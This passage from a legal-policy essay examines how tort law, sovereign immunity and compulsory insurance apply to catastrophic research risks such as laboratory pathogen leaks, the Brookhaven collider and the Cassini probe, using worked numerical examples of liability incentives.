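Businesses that carelessly exposed customers or staff to the virus did not face the flood of lawsuits that many people predicted early in the pandemic. In *Pandemic Harms and Private Law's Limits*, Horwitz, De Diego-Habel and Rodriguez attribute this partly to state laws that gave businesses immunity and partly to the difficulty of proving causation. Somebody who fell ill after eating at a restaurant, for example, could as easily have caught the virus on the bus.

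The victim of a laboratory leak has more to prove, because she must show that the virus came from the laboratory and that the leak caused her infection before she can argue that the laboratory failed to take reasonable care. The difficulty of each step depends heavily on what escaped.

If the leaked strain was already in circulation, many patients would have fallen ill anyway. Suppose 10,000 people in a city would have caught a particular influenza this winter, and a leak of the same strain adds 4,000 cases. The chance that any one patient's infection came from the leak is 4,000 in 14,000, or about 29 percent. This doesn't meet the "more likely than not" standard of proof, so every patient loses and the laboratory pays nothing for the 4,000 infections it caused. If the leak had added 15,000 cases, the chance would be 60 percent. All 25,000 patients would then have a case, and the laboratory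 might pay for 10,000 infections it did not cause. Genetic sequencing can show which infections came from the leak if the laboratory's strain carries recognisable mutations.

With a new pathogen, that difficulty disappears because every infection must go back to the same origin. If the first human case came from a laboratory, so did the shopkeeper's infection, so the parties only have to dispute the origin of the first case.

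The genetic evidence in 2007 was unusually good because the virus on the Surrey farms matched a strain collected in the 1967 epidemic that survived only in laboratories and vaccine plants. But two organisations at Pirbright, the Institute for Animal Health and the vaccine company Merial, worked with the strain and shared a drainage system. The evidence showed which site the virus came from, but not which organisation had let it out or which should have repaired the pipes. This helps explain why, as Farquhar and colleagues report, nobody could attribute negligence to a specific party.

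American courts have a partial answer to this problem. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired in the same direction, and a pellet hit their companion in the eye. He couldn't tell whose it was, so the court required each hunter to prove that it wasn't his. The rule suits a case against two laboratories that were both careless with the same virus, but it doesn't help a claimant who can't show that both were careless, or who can't tell whether the virus came from a laboratory or a bat.

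Whether the virus that causes COVID-19 came from a laboratory is still disputed, and no match with a laboratory strain, like the one at Pirbright, has settled the question. Claimants are also short of evidence, since the laboratory holds the best of it, such as freezer inventories, staff illness records and maintenance logs. An American claimant can demand such records from a defendant, but usually only after the case has survived a motion to dismiss, which Heath's did not. Even a successful demand to EcoHealth would not have provided access to the freezers in Wuhan.

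Proving that a virus came from a laboratory does not prove that carelessness let it out. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the shopkeeper's virus came from our laboratory and, if it did, a 60 percent chance that the skipped filter check was to blame. The chance that both are true is 36 percent. The jury will find for her on both questions if it takes them one at a time, but against her if it asks whether her whole story is more likely than not.

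Several organisations may also share the work. *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington, describes projects in which one company supplies an AI model, another makes the biological material and a third runs the experiment. Each has information the others lack. If courts look for the party in control, as they did in *Heath*, each can blame the other two. NTI adds that an infection can start in one country and harm people in several others, so it is also uncertain which court should hear the case.

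### When research is abnormally dangerous

Under strict liability, the claimant would not have to show that proper care would have stopped the leak. New York courts decide which activities it applies to using six factors from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law written by judges, professors and practising lawyers. No single factor is decisive.

The activity in *Heath* was funding a laboratory, and the Second Circuit noted that the complaint did not allege that the money had gone to gain-of-function work. The factors look quite different when the defendant is a laboratory that deliberately makes a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible.

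| Restatement factor | For strict liability | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk of some harm | Even a small chance of a pandemic is a large expected harm | In most years nothing happens |
| Likelihood that any harm will be great | An escape could kill people on every continent | Many escapes would infect nobody outside the building |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | People make mistakes and equipment fails in the best laboratories | High-containment methods make an escape much less likely |
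| The activity is not in common usage | Few laboratories do this work | Biomedical research in general is widespread |
| The place is inappropriate | Many laboratories are in or near cities | A laboratory is built for this purpose |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Safer methods may answer the same question | The results may help with vaccines and early warning |

On the degree of risk, the judge in *McKinnis* observed that laboratory accidents are rare. That would be a good answer for most kinds of accident, but Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016) argue that for potential pandemic pathogens even a very low probability could be unacceptable because of the harm a pandemic would cause. The Restatement's commentary likewise treats a fairly slight likelihood as sufficient where the possible harm is great enough.

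The courts' reasoning was least convincing on the question of care. All three New York rulings counted the claimants' allegation of negligence against them, because it implied that care would have prevented the leak. Rochon, quoting an earlier case, wrote that reasonable care "would reduce or eliminate the risk", but the Restatement factor is about eliminating the risk, not reducing it. Our laboratory's second containment system, for example, is worth buying but still leaves half the risk. A claimant can consistently say that care would have prevented this leak and that no affordable amount of care would prevent every leak.

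Whether an activity is in common usage depends on how broadly the court describes it, since biomedical research is common but enhancing viruses is not. Under the Restatement's commentary, an activity is in common usage if a great many people in the community do it, as with driving. Blasting fails that test even though builders use explosives every day, and virology would fail it too. A court that followed the commentary closely would therefore have trouble reaching the Second Circuit's conclusion. Shavell would drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon.

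The value of the research is the most difficult factor, for the same reason that benefits were difficult in the Hand test. Rochon gave some weight to the fact that NIH had paid for EcoHealth's work, but government funding decisions can also count against a laboratory. Lingenfelter (2026) reports in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook* that a new government-wide policy prohibits federal support for defined kinds of dangerous gain-of-function research. If a private laboratory carried on with an experiment that the government had refused to fund because of the danger, it could hardly cite official approval as proof of the experiment's value.

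Together, the factors make a reasonable case for strict liability when a laboratory enhances a potential pandemic pathogen, but a weak one for biomedical research as a whole. Even in the pathogen case, a judge who is unsure of their understanding of virology may prefer to apply negligence.

### Keeping the question open

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an American non-profit, wants judges to allow for that distinction. It filed a friend-of-the-court brief in the *Heath* appeal with the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos. Outsiders to a case file such briefs to inform the judges.

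LASST had filed an earlier brief in *McKinnis*, signed by Lipsitch, Lentzos and the molecular biologist Alina Chan, because it was worried about the wording of the trial judge's opinion. It was not trying to change who won. The judge had written that there is no high degree of risk that scientific research will injure people, and LASST feared that a later court might take this to mean that strict liability can never apply to research, however reckless. LASST argued in the brief that laboratory accidents are more common than people suppose, and that the dangers of some pathogen research almost certainly outweigh its benefits. It takes no formal position on how the pandemic began, though it considers a laboratory origin credible.

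The case for keeping strict liability available is strongest where regulators have little authority. When LASST described the project, federal policy on enhanced pathogens covered only federally funded research. The main rules that also bound private laboratories applied to a fixed list of dangerous agents, which officials updated every two years, and a newly altered virus might not be on it. LASST argued that tort law was the only legal restraint on such work. In Undark's *Overseeing the Research That Might Start a Pandemic* (2024), Gerald Epstein, a biosecurity expert who once worked in the White House science office, said he wasn't sure that any private company was doing such research, but thought that if one was, it was largely unregulated.

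NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy that would extend the agency's biosafety guidelines, written for work with recombinant and synthetic genetic material, to all biohazards. Clearer guidelines would make it easier for a plaintiff to prove breach, but not to establish that the laboratory owed a duty of care or to trace a virus to it.

LASST proposes strict liability for dangerous pathogen research done at an inappropriate biosafety level, meaning in a laboratory whose containment is too weak for the organism. The weakness of this proposal is that a claimant who can prove the containment was too weak has more or less proved negligence already. A laboratory working at the right level would still pay nothing for harm it causes despite taking reasonable care, the kind of harm where strict liability would make a difference.

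A legislature could settle the question more clearly by naming the research to which strict liability applies. Pielke's *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research* quotes a 2016 proposal to classify such research as inherently dangerous, which argued that a clearly established rule would give laboratories strong incentives to minimise risk. Laboratories would know before they began an experiment whether strict liability applied, instead of finding out from a judge afterwards.

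### Whether laboratories respond

Suing over laboratory accidents is worth the trouble only if the prospect of a lawsuit changes what people do in laboratories. Epstein also co-wrote the May 2026 RAND report on how tort liability affects the safety incentives of life scientists and the institutions that employ them. In it, Anderson and colleagues treat liability as one tool that policymakers can use against accidents and against deliberate misuse by insiders or outsiders. They conclude that existing knowledge is limited, both about what incentives liability creates and about whether those incentives affect behaviour. The judges who feared a chilling effect on science and the advocates who hope for safer laboratories therefore both have little evidence to rely on.

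The case for deterrence by lawsuit is especially weak for misuse. If a thief takes a virus from our laboratory and releases it, the laboratory will argue that it did not control the thief, and a New York court will start with the same reluctance to impose liability that defeated Heath.

Some older evidence comes from medical research. *The Rise of Litigation in Human Subjects Research* (Mello, Studdert and Brennan, 2003) reported that people injured in medical studies were increasingly suing investigators, universities and the review boards that approve such studies. It predicted that the lawsuits would change the boards profoundly and make their work more legalistic. This suggests that institutions do react to being sued, but the paper predicted this effect rather than measuring it, and a more legalistic board may produce longer forms without making studies safer. The claimants were also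 in a stronger position than the shopkeeper. They had taken part in the research and signed its consent forms, so the investigators could not deny a connection with them.

The university and the scientist may also respond differently to a lawsuit. An employer normally pays for the carelessness of its staff, so damages come from the university's budget or its insurer, while the virologist who designed the experiment keeps her salary and publications. The lawsuit can influence her only if the university acts on it by inspecting her laboratory, charging her grant or refusing permission for her experiments.

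Even an institution that responds perfectly to financial incentives will spend no more on a precaution than it expects the precaution to save in damages. Suppose our laboratory's director has read the New York cases. He gives a future claimant a 70 percent chance of establishing a duty, a 50 percent chance of tracing the virus to him, and a 90 percent chance of persuading a court that he should have bought the second containment system. Her overall chance of winning is then about 32 percent. At those odds, the system would save the laboratory about $1.6 million a year in expected damages, but it costs $3 million.

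If a legislature imposed strict liability, victims would no longer have to prove duty or breach, but the director would still have an even chance that nobody would trace the virus. The system would save him an expected $2.5 million, which is less than it costs, so he still wouldn't buy it. He would buy it only if the chance of tracing a leak rose above 60 percent. Requiring laboratories to deposit the genetic sequence of every strain they hold might raise the chance that far, whichever rule the courts apply.

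## When the government itself runs the experiment

If our laboratory belonged to the US government, the shopkeeper could not sue without the government's consent. This rule, called sovereign immunity, kept injured people from suing the government for much of American history, as Contino and Kuersten (2023) explain in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*. Their best hope was for Congress to pass a private bill, which paid one named claimant. The Congress of 1939 to 1941 passed 315 of the about 2,000 private bills its members introduced, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Dalehite et al. v. United States* (1953).

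The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 was meant to replace this clumsy system. It makes the United States liable for its employees' negligence wherever a private person would be liable under local law. The members of Congress who debated it mostly had road accidents in mind. The shopkeeper would have a good claim under the Act if one of the laboratory's vans hit her.

Her claim over an escaped virus would be much harder. The Act covers only a "negligent or wrongful act or omission", which the Supreme Court has read as ruling out strict liability, so even if pathogen laboratories should be strictly liable, she could not sue a federal one under the Act on that basis. Under the Act, courts can award money after an injury but cannot issue an injunction to stop a dangerous activity. The Act also excludes any claim based on a "discretionary function or duty", even if the official abused that discretion.

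### The ships at Texas City

After the Second World War the US Army had to help feed occupied Germany, Japan and Korea. Shipping food was impractical, so the Army used idle munitions plants to make fertiliser from ammonium nitrate, which had long been used in explosives. Workers coated the grains with a waxy mixture to keep out damp and packed them hot into paper bags labelled as fertiliser. HeinOnline's *The Explosion That Destroyed Texas City* (2025) explains that the coating also made the material prone to spontaneous combustion.

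On 16 April 1947 a fire broke out in the hold of the *Grandcamp*, a French ship loading this fertiliser at Texas City. The ship exploded about an hour later, and a second ship with the same cargo exploded that night. More than 560 people died. The government blamed a smoker in the hold, but the trial judge found that the fertiliser had ignited by itself and that officials had been careless about the coating, the bags, the packing temperature and the label. He awarded $75,000 in a test case over the death of Henry Dalehite. About 300 other claims, worth $200 million in total, depended on the result.

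The Supreme Court rejected the claim by four votes to three. Justice Stanley Reed wrote that "where there is room for policy judgment and decision there is discretion." Three months before the disaster, a railway safety bureau had reported a fire in a wagon of the fertiliser and suggested packing it at a lower temperature. Officers at two of the plants advised against this because cooling would have raised costs or cut production. The majority held that courts could not call such a decision negligent. But the Hand test requires a private firm to weigh the cost of a precaution against the danger, so the exception protects the government in the kind of decision that negligence law is supposed to improve.

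Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting with two colleagues, accepted that the cabinet could decide to send fertiliser abroad without fear of a lawsuit, but he thought the people who carried out the decision still had to take care. He warned that accepting industry custom as a full defence would allow "one free disaster" for every new product. In *Discussion* (1978), the record of a seminar on suing officials, the tort scholar Marshall Shapo noted that the victims' only meaningful remedy was the bills Congress passed for them afterwards.

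Congress left little guidance on how far the exception should reach. According to Cass (1987), who studied the exception for a federal advisory body, most of the legislative history restates it in equally unhelpful terms. The most useful later ruling for the shopkeeper is *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), about a baby who caught polio from a vaccine. The Supreme Court held that officials have no discretion to break a rule that specifies exactly what they must do. If a binding federal rule required the filter check that our laboratory skipped, the shopkeeper could probably sue. But the exception would probably bar a claim based on officials' decision to spend money on research instead of a second containment system.

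Courts have been generous to government experimenters. Johnson cites a 1987 appeals court ruling that applied the exception to safety decisions in atmospheric nuclear tests and so barred claims for radiation injuries. In *Kohl v. United States* (2012), a police bomb technician was leaning into a wrecked car during an exercise run by Oak Ridge National Laboratory when an employee pulled on the door with a winch and the vehicle struck her head. The judges called it a close case, but held that using the winch was part of deciding how to run a research experiment. Johnson argues that if this counts as policy, launching a rocket or operating a particle accelerator does too.

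### Contractors that follow instructions

Private contractors run many federal laboratories, including Brookhaven, so a victim might sue the contractor instead, but the contractor may have a defence of its own. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine pilot who drowned in a crashed helicopter sued its manufacturer over the design of the escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not. Otherwise, plaintiffs could challenge the government's choice of design by suing the company that carried it out.

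The court refused to extend this protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al* (2026). An employee of the contractor Fluor had carried out a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan, and a wounded soldier accused the company of supervising the bomber badly. The defence failed because Fluor had allegedly violated the instructions it was given (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

The same reasoning would probably let the shopkeeper sue a contractor that skipped a filter check its contract required. But if the government had approved a design without the second containment system, the contractor could argue that it had followed instructions, and the government could claim the discretionary exception. The shopkeeper might then have nobody to sue. People who fell ill after the nuclear tests were in this position, because a statute also barred them from suing the contractors. Congress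 set up a compensation scheme for some of them in 1990.

### A collider and a space probe

Johnson, a law professor, thinks the greatest danger lies in experiments whose victims could never be compensated. His first example is the collider at Brookhaven, which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Some physicists wondered whether it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle of "strange matter". The physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson explained that a disaster would require several unlikely things. Strangelets would have to exist, form fairly stable lumps and carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them. A strangelet might then absorb the matter around it until, perhaps years later, the Earth had become a ball about 100 metres across.

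The laboratory's four reviewers first said their bound of 1 in 10,000 left a "comfortable" margin of error, but they dropped the word when they tightened the bound after Kent criticised them. In arguing from the Moon's survival, they also had to assume that collisions between iron nuclei were a good enough substitute for collisions between gold nuclei, because cosmic rays, the fast particles that strike the Moon from space, contain far more iron than gold. If only gold collisions were dangerous, the Moon's survival would be no evidence of safety.

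Three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, made a separate calculation and put the risk at no more than 1 in 500 million a year. They concluded that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this doesn't follow. If the yearly risk were as high as their bound allowed, the chance of disaster over that period would be

1 − (1 − 1/500,000,000)^500,000,000 ≈ 63 percent

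The Brookhaven reviewers then wrote that the CERN bound was 100 million times lower than safety required. Taken literally, this would make a 1 in 5 chance each year of destroying the Earth acceptable. These mistakes are a good reason for somebody else to check the safety case, though they don't show that the collider was dangerous.

Johnson's second example is Cassini, a probe that NASA launched towards Saturn in 1997, powered by 72.3 pounds of plutonium-238, which can cause cancer if inhaled. NASA put the chance of a launch accident at between 1 in 476 and 1 in 1,100, depending on the phase of the flight, but had sealed the plutonium in hardened pellets meant to survive one. In 1999, Cassini was due to pass within 500 miles of the Earth at 42,300 miles an hour to gain speed. The pellets would not have survived hitting the atmosphere at that speed, but NASA thought the chance of this was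 below 1 in a million. Johnson works out from NASA's figures that such an accident would have caused about 5,000 deaths from cancer. Outside scientists gave much higher numbers.

| Source of the estimate | Deaths if Cassini burned up | Expected deaths if the chance is 1 in 1,000,000 | Expected deaths if the chance is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 5,000 | 0.005 | 5 |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 200,000 | 0.2 | 200 |
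| John Gofman, biologist | Up to 1 million | Up to 1 | Up to 1,000 |
| Ernest Sternglass, radiological physicist | 40 million | 40 | 40,000 |

The last column uses a chance of 1 in 1,000, which nobody proposed, to show how much depends on the probability. NASA's estimate was so low only because it treated human error as almost impossible, putting the chance of a fatal software error at 3 in 1 trillion. Cassini passed the Earth safely in August 1999, but weeks later NASA lost another probe, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because some of its software used English units instead of metric ones. That loss makes 3 in 1 trillion very hard to believe, though it doesn't reveal Cassini's true odds, because the two missions were different.

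In an earlier accident, in 1964, a satellite carrying 2.2 pounds of plutonium burned up after a failed launch and spread the plutonium around the world. Johnson attributes 152 deaths to that accident by scaling down NASA's estimate for Cassini. None of the families could have won damages, because nobody can tell which cancers the plutonium caused.

### The gap between two laws

The Administrative Procedure Act, which Congress also passed in 1946, lets courts set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" agency decisions even before anyone is hurt. But its drafters had in mind agencies that regulate other people, for example by deciding what a refinery may emit. It also excludes decisions that the law commits to an agency's discretion, and courts disagree about how many decisions that covers.

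Johnson argues that neither the Administrative Procedure Act nor the Federal Tort Claims Act adequately covers dangerous government experiments. The Administrative Procedure Act allows review in advance, but Congress designed it for regulation. The Federal Tort Claims Act covers physical injuries, but only after they happen, and it exempts the decision to take the risk. He thinks the gap is an accident of timing, because Congress wrote both laws before the era of large government science. The Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of the Department of Energy, which owns Brookhaven, was created weeks after the Administrative Procedure Act.

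Opponents of Cassini tried a third law, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects but doesn't require them to choose the safer option. A federal judge in Hawaii found that NASA had considered everything the law required, and said the court could not second-guess NASA's expertise.

### Why agencies might misjudge their own risks

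Johnson's first reason is self-interest. The physicists who run a collider would die with everyone else, but they get far more than an equal share of the benefit. He compares them to Mike Mullane, a space shuttle astronaut who stayed on the upper deck during re-entry to enjoy the view. Mullane should have been in his seat beside the escape hatch, ready to help the crew bail out, so his four crewmates shared the danger. The argument is sound, but it also applies to private laboratories. Government laboratories differ in that they face less pressure from damages and outside regulators.

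Another worry is that career interests could affect what physicists say about an experiment's risks. In 1957 Samuel Goudsmit, who ran Brookhaven's physics department, wrote that he would refuse the use of its accelerator to anyone who might harm "the cooperative spirit", however good a physicist. This is weak evidence, because he was writing about teamwork, four decades before anyone worried about strangelets. The judge and scholar Richard Posner made the stronger point that all four collider reviewers either planned to take part in the experiments or wanted the results for their own work. His point is consistent with the fact that prominent critics such as Kent and Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, worked elsewhere.

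Johnson also draws on psychology, noting that people give too little weight to distant losses and find it hard to take unprecedented disasters seriously. Experts share these biases and can be especially overconfident. He lists great physicists who wrongly dismissed nuclear fission or chain reactions, though he chose examples in which scientists underestimated a danger. Since judges have these biases too, and people can exaggerate a disaster once it has had enough publicity, the psychology is a good argument for getting a second opinion, but not necessarily from a judge.

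Finally, he expects little from politicians, who will probably have left office before a slow disaster becomes visible. This seems too pessimistic as a general rule. NASA needs the president's approval to launch plutonium, and the government recently withdrew funding from some dangerous virus research. But it withdrew that funding after a pandemic that everyone remembered. Strangelets have never harmed anyone, and a politician who spent time on them might look ridiculous.

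### Asking a court first

Johnson wants judges to decide whether the risk is acceptable before the experiment begins, without deferring to the agency. Congress could amend either of the 1946 laws to allow this, or judges could reinterpret the doctrines that prevent such review. He would limit it to catastrophic and irreversible harms that a small trigger could set off, such as one collision or one navigational error.

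A generalist judge can't redo the physics, but Johnson argues that she can judge how reliable the reviewers are by looking for conflicts of interest, haste, untested theories and long chains of argument. The collider dispute partly supports him. Anyone comfortable with basic probability could have caught the error about 500 million years, and a hostile lawyer would have asked about the reviewers' careers. But no lawyer's question could settle whether iron is a fair substitute for gold, so a judge may learn that a safety review is poor without learning whether the experiment is dangerous.

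The chance that the reviewers made a mistake can also matter more than the risk they calculated. Suppose they put the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the official figure. Nearly all of it comes from the judge's guess about the flaw, for which she has little evidence.

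The Supreme Court has moved in the opposite direction from Johnson. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, it told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), it called for substantial deference to agencies' environmental reviews. Johnson's remedy would therefore almost certainly need an act of Congress.

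It would also need a rule about how much risk is too much. Johnson's model is a 1946 case in which a court stopped a mining company from removing the coal pillars beneath a railway, even though a disaster was unlikely. But in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a preliminary injunction, which stops an activity while a case is pending, requires irreparable harm to be likely, not just possible. No challenge to the collider could have met that standard.

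A court could look at expected deaths instead. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing seven billion people means 700,000 expected deaths, and even a 1 in 500 million chance means 14. But the reviewers' figures were upper bounds, and a court that treated them as estimates would ban experiments because nobody could prove them safer. Plaintiffs should have to offer some positive evidence of danger before the agency has to justify itself, but Johnson doesn't say how much evidence they would need.

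Under any rule, courts would stop some harmless work. Cassini, for example, reached Saturn. The collider had run for fifteen years when Johnson wrote, and Brookhaven staff cited its record as evidence of safety, though he objected that a strangelet might lie dormant longer. A delay would do less damage than a ban. If each life is worth $9 million, losing seven billion people would cost $63 quadrillion, so a year's delay costing $100 million would be worthwhile if it removed a risk of more than about 1 in 630 million. But the same arithmetic would justify a delay for almost any far-fetched theory. A long appeal could also make a probe miss its launch if the timing depends on the positions of the planets.

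So far, courts have avoided deciding how large the risk from such experiments is. Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* had helped start the strangelet debate, sued over the Brookhaven collider in 1999 and 2000 without getting a ruling on its safety. In 2008 he and Luis Sancho sued over American involvement in CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which they feared might create a black hole. A judge in Hawaii dismissed the case and suggested that such disagreements belonged in politics. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, because a speculative fear gave Wagner no right to sue and the American government didn't control CERN. Germany's constitutional court rejected a similar complaint that year, holding that a general distrust of accepted physics was not enough.

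### When the Treasury pays

If the shopkeeper sued our federal laboratory and won, her damages would normally come from the Judgment Fund, a standing account at the Treasury, not from the laboratory's budget. She couldn't sue the scientist who skipped the filter check, because a 1988 law makes the government the defendant when its employees are negligent at work.

In *Discussion*, the law professor William Baxter described how English courts once let victims sue government officials personally. The courts reasoned that the king could do no wrong, so an official who burned down a house could not have been acting for him. Baxter dated the American reversal of this approach to around the Second World War, when Congress began to allow claims against the Treasury and courts began to protect officials. The change gave victims a defendant with money, but officials no longer had to fear paying for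 their own carelessness.

The seminar's participants also debated whether agencies respond to liability at all, and whether they can pass the incentive on to their staff. Jerry Mashaw of Yale told them about a small Kansas town that found insurance against civil rights claims would cost more than its whole budget. The town gave up its charter and took up a collection for the street lights. The story suggests that a public body can respond to liability, and even overreact, when it has to pay from its own budget.

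The second containment system would cost our laboratory $3 million a year. If victims could always sue and win, it would save the Treasury $5 million in expected damages, but the laboratory's director sees only the cost. Charging the laboratory's budget for the risk would correct this, but someone outside the laboratory would have to set the charge.

A government that indemnifies its own research takes the risk, judges whether the risk is acceptable and insures against the harm. When it indemnifies a private laboratory, the officials who promise the money can at least insist on precautions that the laboratory would rather avoid. A promise to pay would still help victims of government research, especially if it covered harm that the discretionary exception now leaves uncompensated. But it would give the scientists no new reason to be careful unless an independent body set the conditions.

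In the 1990s Congress considered such a check for the Department of Energy, which owns Brookhaven. Proposed legislation would have let outside agencies, chiefly the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, regulate the department's nuclear facilities. A task force at the commission supported the idea because it would remove the "inherent conflict of interest" in self-regulation. The effort stalled, and the department was still regulating itself when Johnson wrote in 2016.

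## Damage larger than the laboratory can pay

A private laboratory can't draw on the Treasury to pay damages. Suppose the laboratory owns buildings, equipment and investments worth $1 billion, and an accident there does $100 billion of harm. A court can order it to pay the whole sum, but the victims will share at most $1 billion and bear at least $99 billion of the losses themselves.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) works out how this shortfall affects care. Shavell calls anyone who can't pay the full amount judgment-proof, though some lawyers reserve the term for people who own nothing. Someone with $30,000 has no reason to fear a $100,000 judgment more than a $30,000 one, since either would take everything he has.

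### How rich a laboratory must be to take care

With a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year, our laboratory expects to pay at most $100,000 a year in damages. The second containment system costs $3 million a year and is well worth that to society, but it would save the laboratory at most $100,000 a year. So the director will leave it out, even if he is sure that victims would trace the virus to the laboratory and win their lawsuits.

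To find out how rich the laboratory would have to be before it bought the system, call its assets A, and suppose they are less than $100 billion. Without the system, it expects to pay A/10,000 a year. Under negligence, a laboratory with the system has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, so the purchase is worthwhile if

A/10,000 > $3 million, which means A > $30 billion

Under strict liability, the laboratory still has to pay for any accident that happens with the system running. The system halves the chance of an accident, so it removes only half of the expected bill, and the purchase is worthwhile if

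A/10,000 − A/20,000 > $3 million, which means A > $60 billion

| Laboratory's assets | Expected damages a year without the system | Yearly saving from the system under negligence | Yearly saving from the system under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| $30 billion | $3 million | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| $60 billion | $6 million | $6 million | $3 million |
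| $100 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $5 million |

Only a handful of universities own $30 billion, and a company can limit what it would have to pay by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary. If the subsidiary owns $10 million, it can't pay more than that, so its expected damages are $1,000 a year.

A laboratory's inability to pay in full also weakens the main argument for strict liability, which is that it makes laboratories give up research that does more harm than good. The low-value experiment described earlier earned the laboratory $2 million a year and left $5 million of expected harm. A laboratory with $1 billion would expect to pay only $50,000, so it would continue the experiment. By the same reasoning, strict liability would not stop the high-value experiment. The worry that it would shut down useful science therefore applies mainly to laboratories that are very rich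 or well insured.

### What the calculation assumes

In Shavell's model, a careless injurer pays for every accident, including those that proper care would not have prevented. But courts normally hold a negligent laboratory liable only for harm its negligence caused. If courts could tell which accidents the second system would have prevented, leaving it out would cost the laboratory A/20,000 a year instead of A/10,000. The threshold under negligence would then be $60 billion, the same as under strict liability, so negligence would lose its advantage.

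The model also assumes that courts always know how much care was due, that every accident does the same amount of harm, and that the injurer's care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* challenges the last assumption and finds that, when care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. Under strict liability, a laboratory that might go bankrupt in effect gets a discount on safety spending, because creditors would otherwise take some of that money after an accident. Under negligence it gets no discount, because a careful laboratory never pays damages. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that the effect matters less when accidents are unlikely. In our example, the discount on a $3 million system is 1/20,000 of its price, or $150.

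The assumption that all accidents are the same size matters much more. Suppose our laboratory also has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a smaller leak that would cost $800 million, and the second system would halve that chance too. The laboratory can pay for the smaller leak, so under strict liability the system would save it $4 million a year in expected damages. It would buy the system for that reason alone, and the neighbours would also be better protected from the $100 billion accident.

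### When nobody is left to sue

The larger the disaster, the smaller the share of the damage the laboratory pays. A laboratory that could pay $1 billion would cover 1 percent of a $100 billion loss, but less than a hundredth of 1 percent of $16 trillion, an estimate Pielke cites for the economic cost of COVID-19. If an accident killed everyone, the laboratory would pay nothing, because no claimant, court or defendant would remain. Weil calls such harms "practically non-compensable" in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), and he includes disasters that leave survivors but no working legal system.

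The scientists would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful. But as Weil says in the interview, the prospect of their own death doesn't weigh on people as heavily as the loss of eight billion lives and all future civilisation should. Insurance can't supply the missing incentive. Viscusi and Zeckhauser consider an asteroid large enough to wipe out most of humanity and conclude that insurance would be at best woefully inadequate and probably irrelevant. An insurer that knows it will never have to pay for human extinction has no financial reason to charge for the risk.

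Lawsuits over smaller accidents can still reduce the risk of extinction if the same precautions prevent both, as with the $800 million leak. Weil warns that liability is unlikely to deter enough when a danger gives no such near misses. The strangelet that worried some physicists at Brookhaven would have been such a danger, because it would either have destroyed the Earth or done no harm. For AI, Weil proposes punitive damages in cases that do reach court, to cover risks that nobody could insure.

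### Replacing a remote loss with a yearly bill

If courts still function after a disaster, the main private remedy is to require laboratories to carry liability insurance, because they won't buy enough voluntarily. For our laboratory, full cover for a $100 billion accident would cost $10 million a year at a fair price, which equals the expected payout. Without insurance, the laboratory expects to lose only $100,000 a year, so 99 percent of the premium would pay for damage that victims would otherwise bear. Shavell's 1986 paper shows that a risk-neutral injurer will never buy such a policy, and that a risk-averse one will buy it only if he has enough assets to lose.

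If the law requires full insurance, the laboratory will buy the second containment system to cut its premium from $10 million to $5 million, just as it would under a state indemnity priced by risk. The director faces the cost of the risk every year instead of only after an accident. Under strict liability he would also drop the low-value experiment, because its $5 million premium would exceed the $2 million it earns.

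Requiring a small policy achieves much less. With $10 billion of cover, the system would save only $500,000, by cutting the premium from $1 million to $500,000. In Shavell's later model, an injurer's incentive depends on the sum of its insurance and its own assets. For our laboratory under strict liability, that sum would have to reach $60 billion before the second system was worth buying. Many compulsory policies cover far less than the damage the worst accident could cause, so lawmakers need to check whether the amount they require would change any decision.

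The law could instead require laboratories to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell points out that this excludes people who could easily pay for the harm they expect to cause but not for the worst case. A university with $2 billion can afford a $5 million premium, but a $60 billion asset requirement would close its laboratory even if the research was worth far more than its risks. He concludes that the best requirement is always lower than the possible harm. However, Kim and Koh find in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* that when care reduces the size of the harm instead of its probability, it can be best to ban people who could not pay in full. Laboratory safety involves both kinds of care, since filters make an escape less likely and quick detection of an infected worker keeps an outbreak small.

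### What an insurer can check

All this assumes that the insurer knows whether the second system is there. If it can't observe any precautions, it has to charge every laboratory the same, and a fully insured laboratory gains nothing by spending on safety. Shavell found that compulsory full insurance would then lead injurers to take no care, whereas without insurance they would at least have tried to protect their own assets. He imagines a power company worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. Once insured, it may cut back on inspections and training that the insurer can't see.

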